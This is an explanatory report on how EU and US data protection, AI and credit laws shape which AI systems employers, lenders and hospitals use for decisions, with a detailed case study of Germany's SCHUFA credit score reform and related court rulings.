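# How Data Protection Law Shapes Which AI Systems Decide in Hiring, Credit and Health

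## What the rules require before an organisation chooses an AI system

Data protection law governs how organisations collect, use and share information about identifiable people. The European Union's main text is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and allows regulators to fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Although the GDPR mentions no particular kind of model, it affects which AI systems employers, lenders and hospitals can use for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing someone a job, a loan or a treatment.

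The United States has no general data protection statute and relies on separate laws for credit, health and employment. Public bodies in both the United States and Europe add purchasing rules. An organisation often has to satisfy several of these sets of rules before it compares how well the systems it is considering make decisions.

### Four kinds of system

A lender handling personal loan applications has roughly four options. An employer screening CVs or a hospital ranking patients by urgency has its own versions of them.

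The oldest is a scorecard, a model that adds or subtracts fixed points for a few known factors, so a clerk can recompute any result by hand. The lender might start everyone at 300 points, add 40 for five years at the same address, subtract 60 for a missed payment in the past year, and refuse anyone below 280.

A specialised machine-learning model learns from the lender's past loans instead. A common design combines hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It can pick up interactions that a fixed number of points for each factor would miss. For example, a missed payment may matter a great deal for someone with three other debts but hardly at all for someone with none. The model needs little computing power and runs easily in-house, but nobody can write it out as a short formula.

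Large language models can also read free text, such as bank statements, cover letters and doctors' notes. Some are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A lender can self-host such a model, which means running it on machines the lender controls, so that data does not go to the developer. The lender then decides when the model changes, but must pay for the hardware and the engineers.

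The last option is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Customers usually reach it through servers run by its developer or a cloud company. The lender sends each application to those servers as text and receives an answer. The developer can update or withdraw the model. It can also monitor how the model is used and how it fails (provider monitoring), as far as its contracts allow.

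A lender can combine these options. It might use a frontier model to extract income figures from bank statements, then enter them into a scorecard that produces the decision. The lender has to check the law for each step.

### Where the GDPR bears on the choice

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the body that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A lender remains the controller whichever AI system it picks. A frontier developer that uses the data only to answer the lender's queries is normally a processor. If the developer also trains on the credit applications for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal justification.

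Every use of personal data needs one of six lawful bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, or the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because an applicant who wants the job is hardly free to refuse. A public hospital usually relies on its public task, since public authorities cannot invoke legitimate interests when they carry out their tasks. A private lender has more options. But every basis except consent requires the use of the data to be necessary, and this affects the choice of model. If a scorecard with ten fields predicts default about as well as a language model that reads two years of bank statements, the lender will struggle to show that it needs the statements.

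The general principle of data minimisation requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. A scorecard complies almost by design. A language model's advantage is that it can read the whole CV or patient file, much of which has no bearing on the decision. The principle allows a large input if it improves the result, but the controller must show the improvement and remove any data that does not contribute to it before sending the input.

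The GDPR is stricter about special-category data, such as data on health, ethnicity or religion, and forbids its use unless an exception applies. Hospitals can rely on an exception for medical care under professional secrecy, but lenders and employers mostly have no exception. Free text creates a problem for them because a CV can reveal a disability or a trade-union post that no field on a form asked for. Unlike a scorecard, a language model receives this information unless someone removes it first. The prohibition also complicates tests for bias, which need data on the groups the law protects and so depend on narrow exceptions.

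Article 28 requires a contract with every processor. The processor must act only on documented instructions, keep the data secure, get the controller's authorisation before bringing in subcontractors, delete or return the data at the end, and allow audits. A hospital that uses an AI company's frontier model needs such a contract, but one that runs an open-weight model on its own machines does not need one with the model's developer, who never sees a patient record. A small clinic will usually have to accept the AI company's standard terms. Those terms may offer zero data retention, under which the provider does not store inputs and outputs after answering. If data leaves the European Economic Area, the rules on transfers abroad also apply, which gives some hospitals another reason to self-host.

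Before processing starts, the lender must also write a data protection impact assessment. Article 35 requires one for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similar effects. It also requires one for large-scale use of health data, so a hospital usually needs one too. The controller must describe the processing, justify its necessity and proportionality, and set out the risks and the measures against them. A lender will find it hard to justify necessity if it never considered a simpler system.

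People also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision, and about its likely consequences for them. In 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in a dispute over an Austrian credit score that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and that a complex formula is not enough. The scorecard meets this requirement well, because an applicant who scores 240 points can learn that the missed payment lowered the score by 60 and that the loan would have been approved without it. For a model built from decision trees, analysts can estimate afterwards how much each factor contributed. A language model can write fluent reasons on request, but those reasons are another output and may not match the process that produced the recommendation.

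### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22, the GDPR's most direct rule on automated decisions, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, describes the restricted decisions as those made by technical means "without meaningful human involvement", and connects Article 22 with an €825 million fine on Uber.

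There are three exceptions. A controller may take a solely automated decision if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards; or
- the person has given explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A further paragraph bars solely automated decisions that use special-category data, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows the use for reasons of substantial public interest. A doctor may therefore consult a model about a patient's records under the exception for medical care, but a hospital cannot rely on that exception to let the model alone decide to refuse treatment.

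Article 22 applies to a scorecard simple enough to work out by hand as much as to a frontier model, provided that a machine runs it and no person meaningfully intervenes. It therefore affects staffing directly and the choice of system only indirectly. A lender can keep human reviewers, but for their review to be meaningful they need the authority, information and time to change the outcome, and the system must give them something they can assess. A clerk who approves every recommendation does not meet this standard. Alternatively, the lender can automate fully under an exception and prepare to answer challenges. Both options favour systems whose results someone can explain. A company that sells scores and leaves the decision to others may still fall under the article, because the Court of Justice held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that producing a score can itself be the decision if lenders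 draw strongly on it.

### The AI Act, and why its main duties are not yet due

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems much as older laws regulate products. It classifies systems as high-risk according to their use, and the listed uses include recruitment, the credit scoring of individuals, access to public healthcare services and emergency triage. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design for human oversight. Organisations that use these systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the systems and monitor the systems' performance.

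Lawmakers first set these duties to start in August 2026, but have since postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and later still for AI inside products such as medical devices. The member states gave final approval on 29 June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the change took effect in July. A European lender choosing a system in December 2026 must therefore comply fully with the GDPR, but the AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply for another year.

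The Act's duties for high-risk systems can still influence the purchase. If experts set all of a scorecard's points by hand, it probably falls outside the Act's definition of AI, which excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. An employer that turns a general-purpose frontier model into a CV-ranking tool may become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the heavier duties. If it buys a finished recruitment product instead, most of those duties stay with the vendor. Systems already in use on the starting date generally come under the duties only once their design changes significantly. This favours installing a system before that date and leaving its design unchanged, which is easier with a scorecard or a self-hosted model than with a service that its developer keeps updating.

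### American sector laws and purchasing rules

The GDPR applies to personal data in every sector, while American federal law mostly regulates particular acts in particular industries. An American lender doesn't need the lawful basis that the GDPR requires for processing personal data, and its customers have no general federal right to a human decision. But lenders, employers and other users of consumer data must send a person an adverse action notice after an unfavourable decision, and for credit the notice must give specific reasons. A complex model therefore causes trouble when the lender has to give its reasons for a refusal.

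In the United States, health privacy law requires a hospital or insurer to have a contract, called a business associate agreement, with a supplier before the supplier handles patient data for it. If a frontier provider will not sign one, the hospital cannot send it patient records, however good the model is. Employers must follow discrimination law and, in some states and cities, newer rules on hiring tools. The GDPR applies one set of duties to employers, lenders and hospitals, whereas in the United States they could face different legal questions even if they used the same model.

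Purchasing rules also limit which systems an organisation can choose. A public body may have to buy from an approved list, demand a security certificate, or keep data within national borders. FedRAMP, the American programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, examines how a service protects government data, but not whether a model running on that service ranks applicants fairly. A rule like this can exclude either the more accurate or the less accurate of two systems without anyone having checked their decisions. Private companies create the same effect when their security departments reject suppliers that fail a security questionnaire.

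### The Digital Omnibus

The European rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act. The Commission said the package would save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The AI Act amendments became law in July, but the data protection amendments are still under negotiation.

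The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June, reproduces the Commission's proposal with the Council's edits. The Commission proposed recasting the right in Article 22 as a permission for controllers to take solely automated decisions, but only in the three listed situations. Since the Court of Justice already treats the article as a prohibition with exceptions, this change alone would alter little. The larger change was that automation could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken the same decision. An accompanying recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation, added that a controller with several equally effective automated solutions should use the less intrusive one. For the lender, the proposal would have removed an argument for keeping reviewers and added one for the scorecard, at least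 where the scorecard performs as well as its rivals.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, deleted the Article 22 amendment in its draft of February 2026, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups. A presidency note of 11 June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), lists the GDPR simplifications then on offer and includes none on automated decisions. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). It is less certain whether that position changes Article 22. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers the main GDPR changes without mentioning one to Article 22, though a short news report could easily omit it.

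The October position is clearer on legitimate interests. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), a new Article 88bis would state that controllers may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. This would cover a lender that runs a model as well as the company that trained it. The controller would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, who could object whatever the lawful basis. Article 22 would still apply, so a lender with a lawful basis for running the model would also need an exception under that article before letting the model refuse people on its own.

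This reverses the Council's view of a few months earlier. In the June note, the presidency wanted such a statement only in a recital, because singling out one lawful basis in the binding text could suggest a hierarchy among bases that the GDPR treats as equal, and special wording for AI could amount to a special regime. Latvia had made the related complaint, in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), a collection of governments' comments, that rules for a single technology undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. This matters when choosing a system, because an employer with a machine-learning model could cite an article written for AI, while an employer with a hand-built scorecard would have only the general rule.

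In December 2026 the original Article 22 is still the law, and any change to it is unsettled because the European Parliament does not yet have a position. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament should have one in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the Council and Commission. A joint draft from two parliamentary committees in June largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026).

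The best argument for loosening Article 22 is legal certainty. A bank could always hire more clerks, so on a strict reading automation is never necessary for a loan contract, and the exception for contractual necessity is almost useless for the routine, high-volume decisions it seems to describe. The proposal would have settled the point and kept people's right to human intervention afterwards. Business groups also want lower costs. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business confederation, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was retreating from simplification and that the package had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction.

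EDRi objects that companies could more easily justify automated decisions that could lead to a contract. These include decisions on job applications as well as loans. The remaining safeguards depend on the person noticing the decision, suspecting an error and asking for a human to review it, which a rejected applicant with many other applications pending may never do. The EU's data protection authorities raised serious concerns about the wider package in February (SCL, *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*, 2026). According to White, they most strongly opposed a narrower definition of personal data, which the Council has since dropped.

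Article 88bis has drawn the angriest response. In *AI* (2026), noyb, the campaign group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, argues that the article would make almost any processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. If Cornelißen is right that the balancing test survives, that is an overstatement. The group makes a stronger point when it says that the promised safeguards, such as the right to object, add nothing because they already apply. It also counts Germany among the supporters, but Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council position. Germany's known complaints were about trade secrets, cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, so its vote is weak evidence of its view of Article 88bis.

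The lack of an impact assessment weakens the case for reform more than the case against it. The presidency acknowledged in June that this had made the negotiations harder. The €5 billion figure covers the whole package, including the cookie rules. It doesn't show how much lenders or employers would save from a looser Article 22, or how many more people would receive a wrong decision.

### Five questions for every case

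Compliance does not show that a decision has improved. A hospital can satisfy every duty above with a system that misses sick patients. A bank can also breach a duty while using an accurate and fair system. Five questions help to distinguish compliance from better decisions.

1. **Which system did the rule favour?** The comparison is with what the organisation would probably have chosen without the rule. A bank that used a scorecard before the GDPR and still uses one has not necessarily responded to anything.

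2. **How accurate is it?** For a credit score, one standard measure is the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted had a worse score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A coin toss achieves 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Lenders often quote the Gini coefficient, which is twice that figure minus one, so 0.75 becomes 0.5. Neither number reveals who bears the errors, and a test on old data may flatter a model that meets different applicants now.

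3. **Can it be tested for bias?** A tester needs to know which group each person belongs to, and needs a system that stays the same long enough to measure. If an employer's tool passes 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio of the two rates is 0.6. That is a reason to investigate, not yet proof of discrimination, and without the data on sex nobody could have calculated it.

4. **Can the affected person contest the result?** They have to know that a decision took place, learn reasons specific enough to dispute, and reach someone with the power to change it. How often challenges succeed is better evidence than the existence of a complaints form.

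5. **Who watches it after deployment?** The organisation itself, the provider, an auditor and a regulator may each see part of the picture. Privacy rules can work against oversight here. Self-hosting and zero data retention keep patients' records away from the developer, and they also keep the developer from seeing the model's mistakes. If the hospital has nobody to look for them, they may go unnoticed.

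## Germany's main credit bureau replaces its score

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, is a private company that collects data on how people borrow and pay. It sells a score for each applicant to banks, phone companies and shops. SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a review of complaints published by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a score that uses 12 published criteria instead of about 250 data attributes.

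By then the Court of Justice had ruled twice against the way credit bureaus worked. The details leave some doubt about whether the new score was a direct result of these rulings, although it looks like one because the law required explanations and the company moved to a model it could explain.

### From 250 attributes to twelve

People who asked about their old score might learn that SCHUFA used logistic regression, a method that multiplies each factor by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. They did not learn which details counted or how much, as the law professor Blasek (2025) explained in a conference talk. Secrecy was a bigger obstacle than complexity, because logistic regression is closely related to the scorecard and anyone with the weights and the data could have recomputed the old score.

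Consumers also saw a different number from the one lenders used. SCHUFA gave consumers a general "base score", while companies bought one of six industry-specific scores. In Blasek's example, someone with a base score of 99.62 per cent had 9955 points with banks and 9988 with mail-order companies.

According to SCHUFA, the new score runs from 100 to 999, and consumers can add up the points from each criterion themselves. Companies in every industry receive the same score for a given consumer, who can see it in a free online account. Expatica, a website for people living abroad, lists several of the criteria, none of which measures income or savings: payment defaults, the age of the oldest bank account and credit card, time at the current address, recent enquiries about financial products, and instalment loans taken out in the past year.

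The published points show how much a default lowers a score. The figures in the second column below come from Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, a briefing for clients of PwC's German legal arm. The other two columns follow by subtraction.

| Payment record | Points | Loss against a clean record | Highest total still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
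| No default on file | 264 | 0 | 999 |
| Default just settled | 100 | 164 | 835 |
| Settled one year ago | 135 | 129 | 870 |
| Settled two years ago | 152 | 112 | 887 |

SCHUFA calculates no score for someone with an unsettled default. Two years after paying, the person has regained 52 of the 164 lost points. The remaining 112 return only when SCHUFA deletes the entry.

One man in vzbv's review was puzzled by his score of 695, because he had more than €300,000 in cash and no debts. The points reflect a person's history of contracts and payments, so a rich person with few contracts or a recent change of address can score poorly. Someone who settled a default yesterday could in principle score 835 with full marks on everything else.

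### When a score counts as a decision

The first of the two judgments, C-634/21 of December 2023, began with a loan refusal in Germany after SCHUFA had sent the lender a poor score. When the applicant asked for an explanation, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

The Court of Justice disagreed. It read "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will pay. SCHUFA's calculation was automatic, and it significantly affected the applicant because a lender that relies heavily on a score will almost always refuse someone whose score is too low.

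The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If the lender alone were treated as making the decision, the bureau would not have to explain the logic behind the score to the applicant. The lender would have to explain it but could not, because it did not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) pointed out that this leaves a bureau with few legal grounds for scoring people. A bureau usually has no contract with the people it scores, so unless a law permits the scoring, it would need their explicit consent, which people with bad payment records have little reason to give.

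The judgment did not define how much reliance on a score is too much. A bank that refuses everyone below a fixed score clearly draws strongly on it, but the case is less clear if the bank also considers income, past transactions and a clerk's opinion. Bureaus and lenders therefore have a reason to present the score as one input among many.

The second judgment, C-203/22 of February 2025, concerned an Austrian phone company that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand.

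In this case, the Court held that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation, and neither is a description of every step in the calculation, since most people could not follow it. The explanation must let the person check their data and contest the result. The Court suggested that a company could do this by telling the person how far different data would have changed the outcome. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

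Under SCHUFA's points system, someone with a newly settled default can learn that their score would be 164 points higher without that default. They still can't tell whether the extra points would have secured the loan, because lenders set their own cut-offs, which the new score doesn't show.

### An Austrian ban and a Hamburg fine

Within two weeks of the second judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit bureaus' trade association about it. In September 2025 the authority applied both judgments to the Austrian bureau KSV1870.

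The complainant had used an agent to apply for electricity and gas from the supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. Within a minute he received a welcome email and then a refusal on credit grounds. The supplier's computer had fetched his "RiskIndicator" from KSV1870, a score where higher is worse, and apparently rejected anyone who scored 400 or above. He said his score was 403. After he complained, the supplier offered him a different tariff, but by then he had signed a more expensive contract elsewhere. KSV1870 later reviewed the score by hand and improved it.

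The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) found that both companies had made automated decisions, but only the bureau's was unlawful. KSV1870 had no contract with the man and no consent from him, and no law authorised the scoring. The supplier could rely on the exception for contracts. It received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month, and the authority considered it unreasonable to check them by hand. The authority estimated that even 6,000, at half an hour each, would take 3,000 hours, the work of about 18 full-time employees.

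That is a generous reading of "necessary", and the calculation behind it is questionable. The supplier could have reviewed only the applications that failed the automatic check, since few accepted applicants would object. If a tenth failed, reviewing them at the same pace would take 300 hours a month, or roughly two employees.

Both companies' explanations were also inadequate. KSV1870 had told the man that each variable could have a positive, negative or neutral effect on his score. The authority dismissed this as trivial because no other effect is conceivable. It ordered both companies to explain, in terms an average person could understand, which of his data they used, the statistical principles involved, how each input affected the result, and what the score could mean for a contract.

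The order stopped KSV1870 from using this one man's data for decisive scores without his consent, but did not ban the RiskIndicator for everyone else. According to noyb (2025), which represented him, the order was not final and both companies were likely to appeal, which would normally suspend the order.

In the same month, Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI (2025), announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company. An automated system had rejected several people's credit card applications despite their good credit records, and the company did not give them adequate information when they asked why. datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, describes its answers as boilerplate. The company was fined for failing to inform people, so a company using a complicated model could have avoided the fine by explaining each refusal properly, though a simple model would have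 made this easier.

### What the German and Austrian courts now require

The law became clearer, and in one respect narrower, in 2026. In June Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled on the case of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. A lower court had ordered the bureau to explain the score because such scores can determine whether a customer may pay by instalments. The higher court overturned that ruling because the possibility of such a decision was not enough, and the lower court had not established that anyone had made one about this man.

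Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled similarly on 21 October in four cases against SCHUFA. A court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose how it weighted its data. The Federal Court set those judgments aside and sent the cases back, which SCHUFA celebrated as a win.

The written reasons are less favourable to the company. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), the judges rejected SCHUFA's general argument that explaining the weights would reveal a protected algorithm. If a score really decided whether a company would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. The Dresden court must now determine whether the scores had that effect for the four claimants.

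The judges also made this easier to prove. They named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers, who cannot see how a bank reaches its decision. If a refusal closely follows a score, courts should now presume that the score caused it. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, the commentator Hubrig (2026) welcomes this as an end to the bank and SCHUFA blaming each other.

Hubrig objects that people must be refused before they can learn how the score works. This matters to anyone who wants to correct a mistake before applying for a mortgage. The new SCHUFA score partly solves the problem because anyone can look up the points in advance, which is more than the Federal Court requires.

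### Did the law cause the change?

SCHUFA calls its new transparency voluntary. It says that the old scores dated from 2016, that small loans and comparison websites had since changed how people borrow, and that consumers wanted more control over their data. It doesn't mention the courts. Huertas reports that other commentators thought the judgments had made greater transparency unavoidable. Blasek lists the Court of Justice and a draft German law on scoring among the reasons.

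The dates fit either account. Companies could test the new score from April 2025, 16 months after the first judgment and two months after the second. But SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, had begun to open up the company's methods shortly after taking office, according to a *Handelsblatt* article republished by the trade body BIIA. That was about five years earlier, before either judgment but after the GDPR took effect, and consumer groups had long been criticising SCHUFA's secrecy.

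Other bureaus are a better comparison because the same judgments bind them. Legal pressure alone evidently does not make a bureau publish the points behind its score. Huertas warns lenders that some bureaus have not made comparable reforms, and KSV1870 was still defending its explanations to the Austrian regulator in March 2025, after the second judgment.

Neither judgment required a small number of criteria. SCHUFA could have kept its 250 attributes and written individual explanations for people who asked. With 68 million people on file, that might have been expensive, and an explanation with 12 parts is much easier to produce. Most likely, the law made a simple score more attractive to a company that already wanted to improve its reputation. Without the judgments, SCHUFA would probably have replaced its 2016 score eventually, but it would have had less reason to publish the points.

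The law more directly affected how long SCHUFA stores data. SCHUFA used to keep insolvency records for up to three years, although the public register deletes them after six months. The Court of Justice rejected the longer period, and SCHUFA now also deletes the records after six months.

By March 2026 only about a quarter of the companies that bought SCHUFA's industry scores had switched to the new score, Huertas reports, and the old scores will remain available until the end of 2028. A consumer can therefore look up an excellent new score and still be refused because of an old one. SCHUFA's statement that companies and consumers see the same score is true only of companies that have switched.

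Banks must notify their supervisor and get its approval before they switch to the new score, and they have to adapt their own software, so the slow start does not prove that lenders distrust the score. The figure also counts companies, not credit decisions, so use of the new score could rise quickly if a few large banks switched.

### Accuracy and fairness

Dropping more than 200 attributes could make a score less accurate. If so, lenders will refuse more people who would have repaid and approve more who will fail to repay. Dropping them could also make little difference, since many of the attributes may have carried nearly the same information.

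SCHUFA reports that, under the new score, 83 per cent of consumers stay in the same class, 9 per cent rise and 8 per cent fall, most often from "excellent" to "good". If those shares applied to everyone on file, about 5.4 million people would have dropped a class.

These figures measure agreement with the old score. A new score that copied the old one, errors included, would keep 100 per cent of people in their class. To compare accuracy, a tester would calculate both scores for the same applicants, wait a year or more to see who defaulted, and work out the Gini coefficient for each score. SCHUFA says that tests by its corporate customers confirmed the new score's high predictive accuracy, but Huertas, who reports this, gives no Gini coefficient or error rate. The customers' opinion is some evidence, because they lose money if the score is poor. An independent test with published results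 would be much stronger evidence, particularly for applicants near a cut-off, where a small loss of accuracy changes the most decisions.

An accurate formula can also produce a bad score from wrong data. One man in vzbv's review wanted to correct the age of his address, which affects the score, but SCHUFA asked him for an official certificate that he would have to pay for. When asked how common wrong entries are, the German government replied in *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026) that it had no findings and referred the question to the data protection authorities of the federal states, which supervise the bureaus.

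The complaints to vzbv came from March to May 2026, just after the launch. Some people had dropped a class without any change in their finances and could not find out why, even after asking SCHUFA. The federation selected striking cases, so they don't show how many consumers had this problem. But they show that publishing the points does not always give people an explanation they can use. A consumer can see that they lost points for a recent move without understanding why moving should make anyone less likely to pay.

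Several complaints concern age. SCHUFA says that age, origin, sex and name do not enter the score, according to the consumer-finance site Biallo (2026). Huertas includes age in his list of criteria, but the list is probably mistaken, because it also omits time at the current address, which the complaints show does count. Even without using age, a score that rewards an old bank account and an old credit card will favour older people. One 22-year-old told advisers that he was losing points simply for being at the start of adult life.

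Lower scores for young people could be fair, because the young may default more often. To check, a tester would have to compare default rates among people with the same score. If 22-year-olds with 700 points defaulted less often than 50-year-olds with 700 points, the score would overstate the risk of lending to the young. SCHUFA could run this test for age and sex, since the October judgments list date of birth and gender among the data it holds. Testing for ethnic origin would be much harder, because the GDPR restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin.

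Data protection law itself creates one of these problems. Someone who moves to a cheaper bank can lose points for closing an old account, and vzbv notes that privacy rules may prevent SCHUFA from counting a contract indefinitely after it ends. The rule that requires SCHUFA to delete defaults after a time can also erase years of good behaviour from its records. SCHUFA says it is working on a solution.

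### Lenders' own models and the new credit rules

Banks have never relied on SCHUFA alone, since they also know an applicant's income and often their account transactions. Huertas suggests that lenders check whether the simpler score still separates good risks from bad ones well enough, and consider using more data or internal models if it does not.

A lender that used its own model to replace the detail SCHUFA removed would move part of the decision from a score with published points to a model that outsiders cannot see. That model could be built from decision trees using machine learning, or include a language model that reads bank statements. Retailers have combined scores in this way for years. In 2019, the mail-order company in the Austrian case could already use an external bureau, its own group's bureau or an internal score. Because internal scoring is not new, its existence does not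 show that lenders are replacing the lost detail. Finding out would require comparing the models of lenders that have switched to the new score with those of lenders that have not.

In the KSV1870 case, the bureau could not justify a decisive score, but the company that wanted to sign a contract could justify an automatic refusal. If other regulators follow that reasoning, lenders are legally safest producing decisive scores themselves. They still owe applicants an explanation, but they do not have to publish anything comparable to SCHUFA's table of points.

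The EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, closes part of this gap. When a lender's check of a consumer's ability to repay involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for human intervention. The lender must then explain the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. It must also listen to the consumer's view and, if asked, review the decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must tell the consumer about the automated processing and how to contest the result.

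These rights cover more decisions than Article 22 does. They apply whenever the check involves automated processing, so a bank can't avoid them by having a clerk approve the computer's recommendation. They also cover the lender's internal model as well as a bureau's score. How much they help will depend on the quality of the reviews, and two weeks after the start date there is no evidence on that.

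The directive also requires lenders to base their assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, spending and other financial circumstances, and to collect only what is necessary and proportionate to the loan. This makes it harder to rely on the SCHUFA score alone, which leaves out income, and gives lenders another reason to maintain their own models. Lenders may not use special-category data or information from social networks. This complicates the use of language models on bank statements, where payments to a clinic or a trade union can reveal special-category data.

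The law that the Bundestag passed in April 2026 to implement the directive also adds a rule on scoring, section 37a, to the Federal Data Protection Act. The rule specifies which kinds of data a score may use and what consumers must be told about the score. vzbv describes it as the first comprehensive legal basis for scoring in Germany. SCHUFA may now have the legal authorisation that KSV1870 lacked, but vzbv doubts whether the rule reliably covers every score that companies buy from outside providers.

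The directive applies only to credit. An ordinary contract for electricity or phone service, which people pay for as they use it, does not count as credit. The directive would therefore not have given either of the two Austrians a right to human review, and they would still have had to rely on the GDPR.

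## American lenders must state why they refused

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, decades before the GDPR. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 covers the information lenders buy about people, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 covers the lending decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes most of the detailed rules under both.

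### A data protection law for credit reports

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) governs credit bureaus such as Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, other companies that sell reports on people, and the lenders, employers and landlords that use those reports. It contains much of what a European would expect from a data protection law. A bureau may release a report only for purposes the law lists, including credit, insurance and employment, and an employer also needs the person's written permission. The bureau must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, and must drop most negative entries after seven years. People can see their files and dispute entries. After a dispute, the bureau usually has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything it cannot verify.

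A lender that refuses someone even partly because of such a report must send an adverse action notice. If the lender used a numerical credit score, it must disclose the score and the range of possible scores, according to a Federal Reserve outline of the act. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that a lender must also send a notice when it bases the refusal on information from certain other third parties or from a company in the same group.

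These rules affect the data a lender uses but do not restrict the kind of model. A language model can read a bank's own records of a customer's account without triggering these duties, because those records are not a consumer report, but a profile bought from a data broker for a credit decision usually is. The question of what counts as a consumer report also arises in hiring, where applicants have sued the software company Eightfold over its scores.

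The FCRA lets applicants dispute wrong entries in their credit reports, but it gives them nothing to dispute if every entry is correct and the model still misjudges them.

### Specific and accurate reasons

ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, religion and age. Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976. According to the legislative history in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, lawmakers wanted applicants to learn, for example, that they had lived in the area too briefly or already owed too much, instead of only that they had failed to meet the lender's standards.

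Regulation B, which implements the act, requires a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons for a refusal to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose every principal reason, even one that looks odd, such as the age of a car. It need not explain how a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders have to explain much less than the EU's Court of Justice required in the Austrian phone case.

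A lender also cannot satisfy ECOA by listing the factors that lowered the applicant's credit score. The credit bureau may have lowered the score because of a late payment, while the lender refused the loan because of low income. In that case, the lender must tell the applicant that income was the reason.

In 2022 the CFPB applied these principles to AI, telling lenders in Circular 2022-03 not to use complex algorithms if they could not then give specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that a lender could not tick a reason on the bureau's sample form unless it matched the real one.

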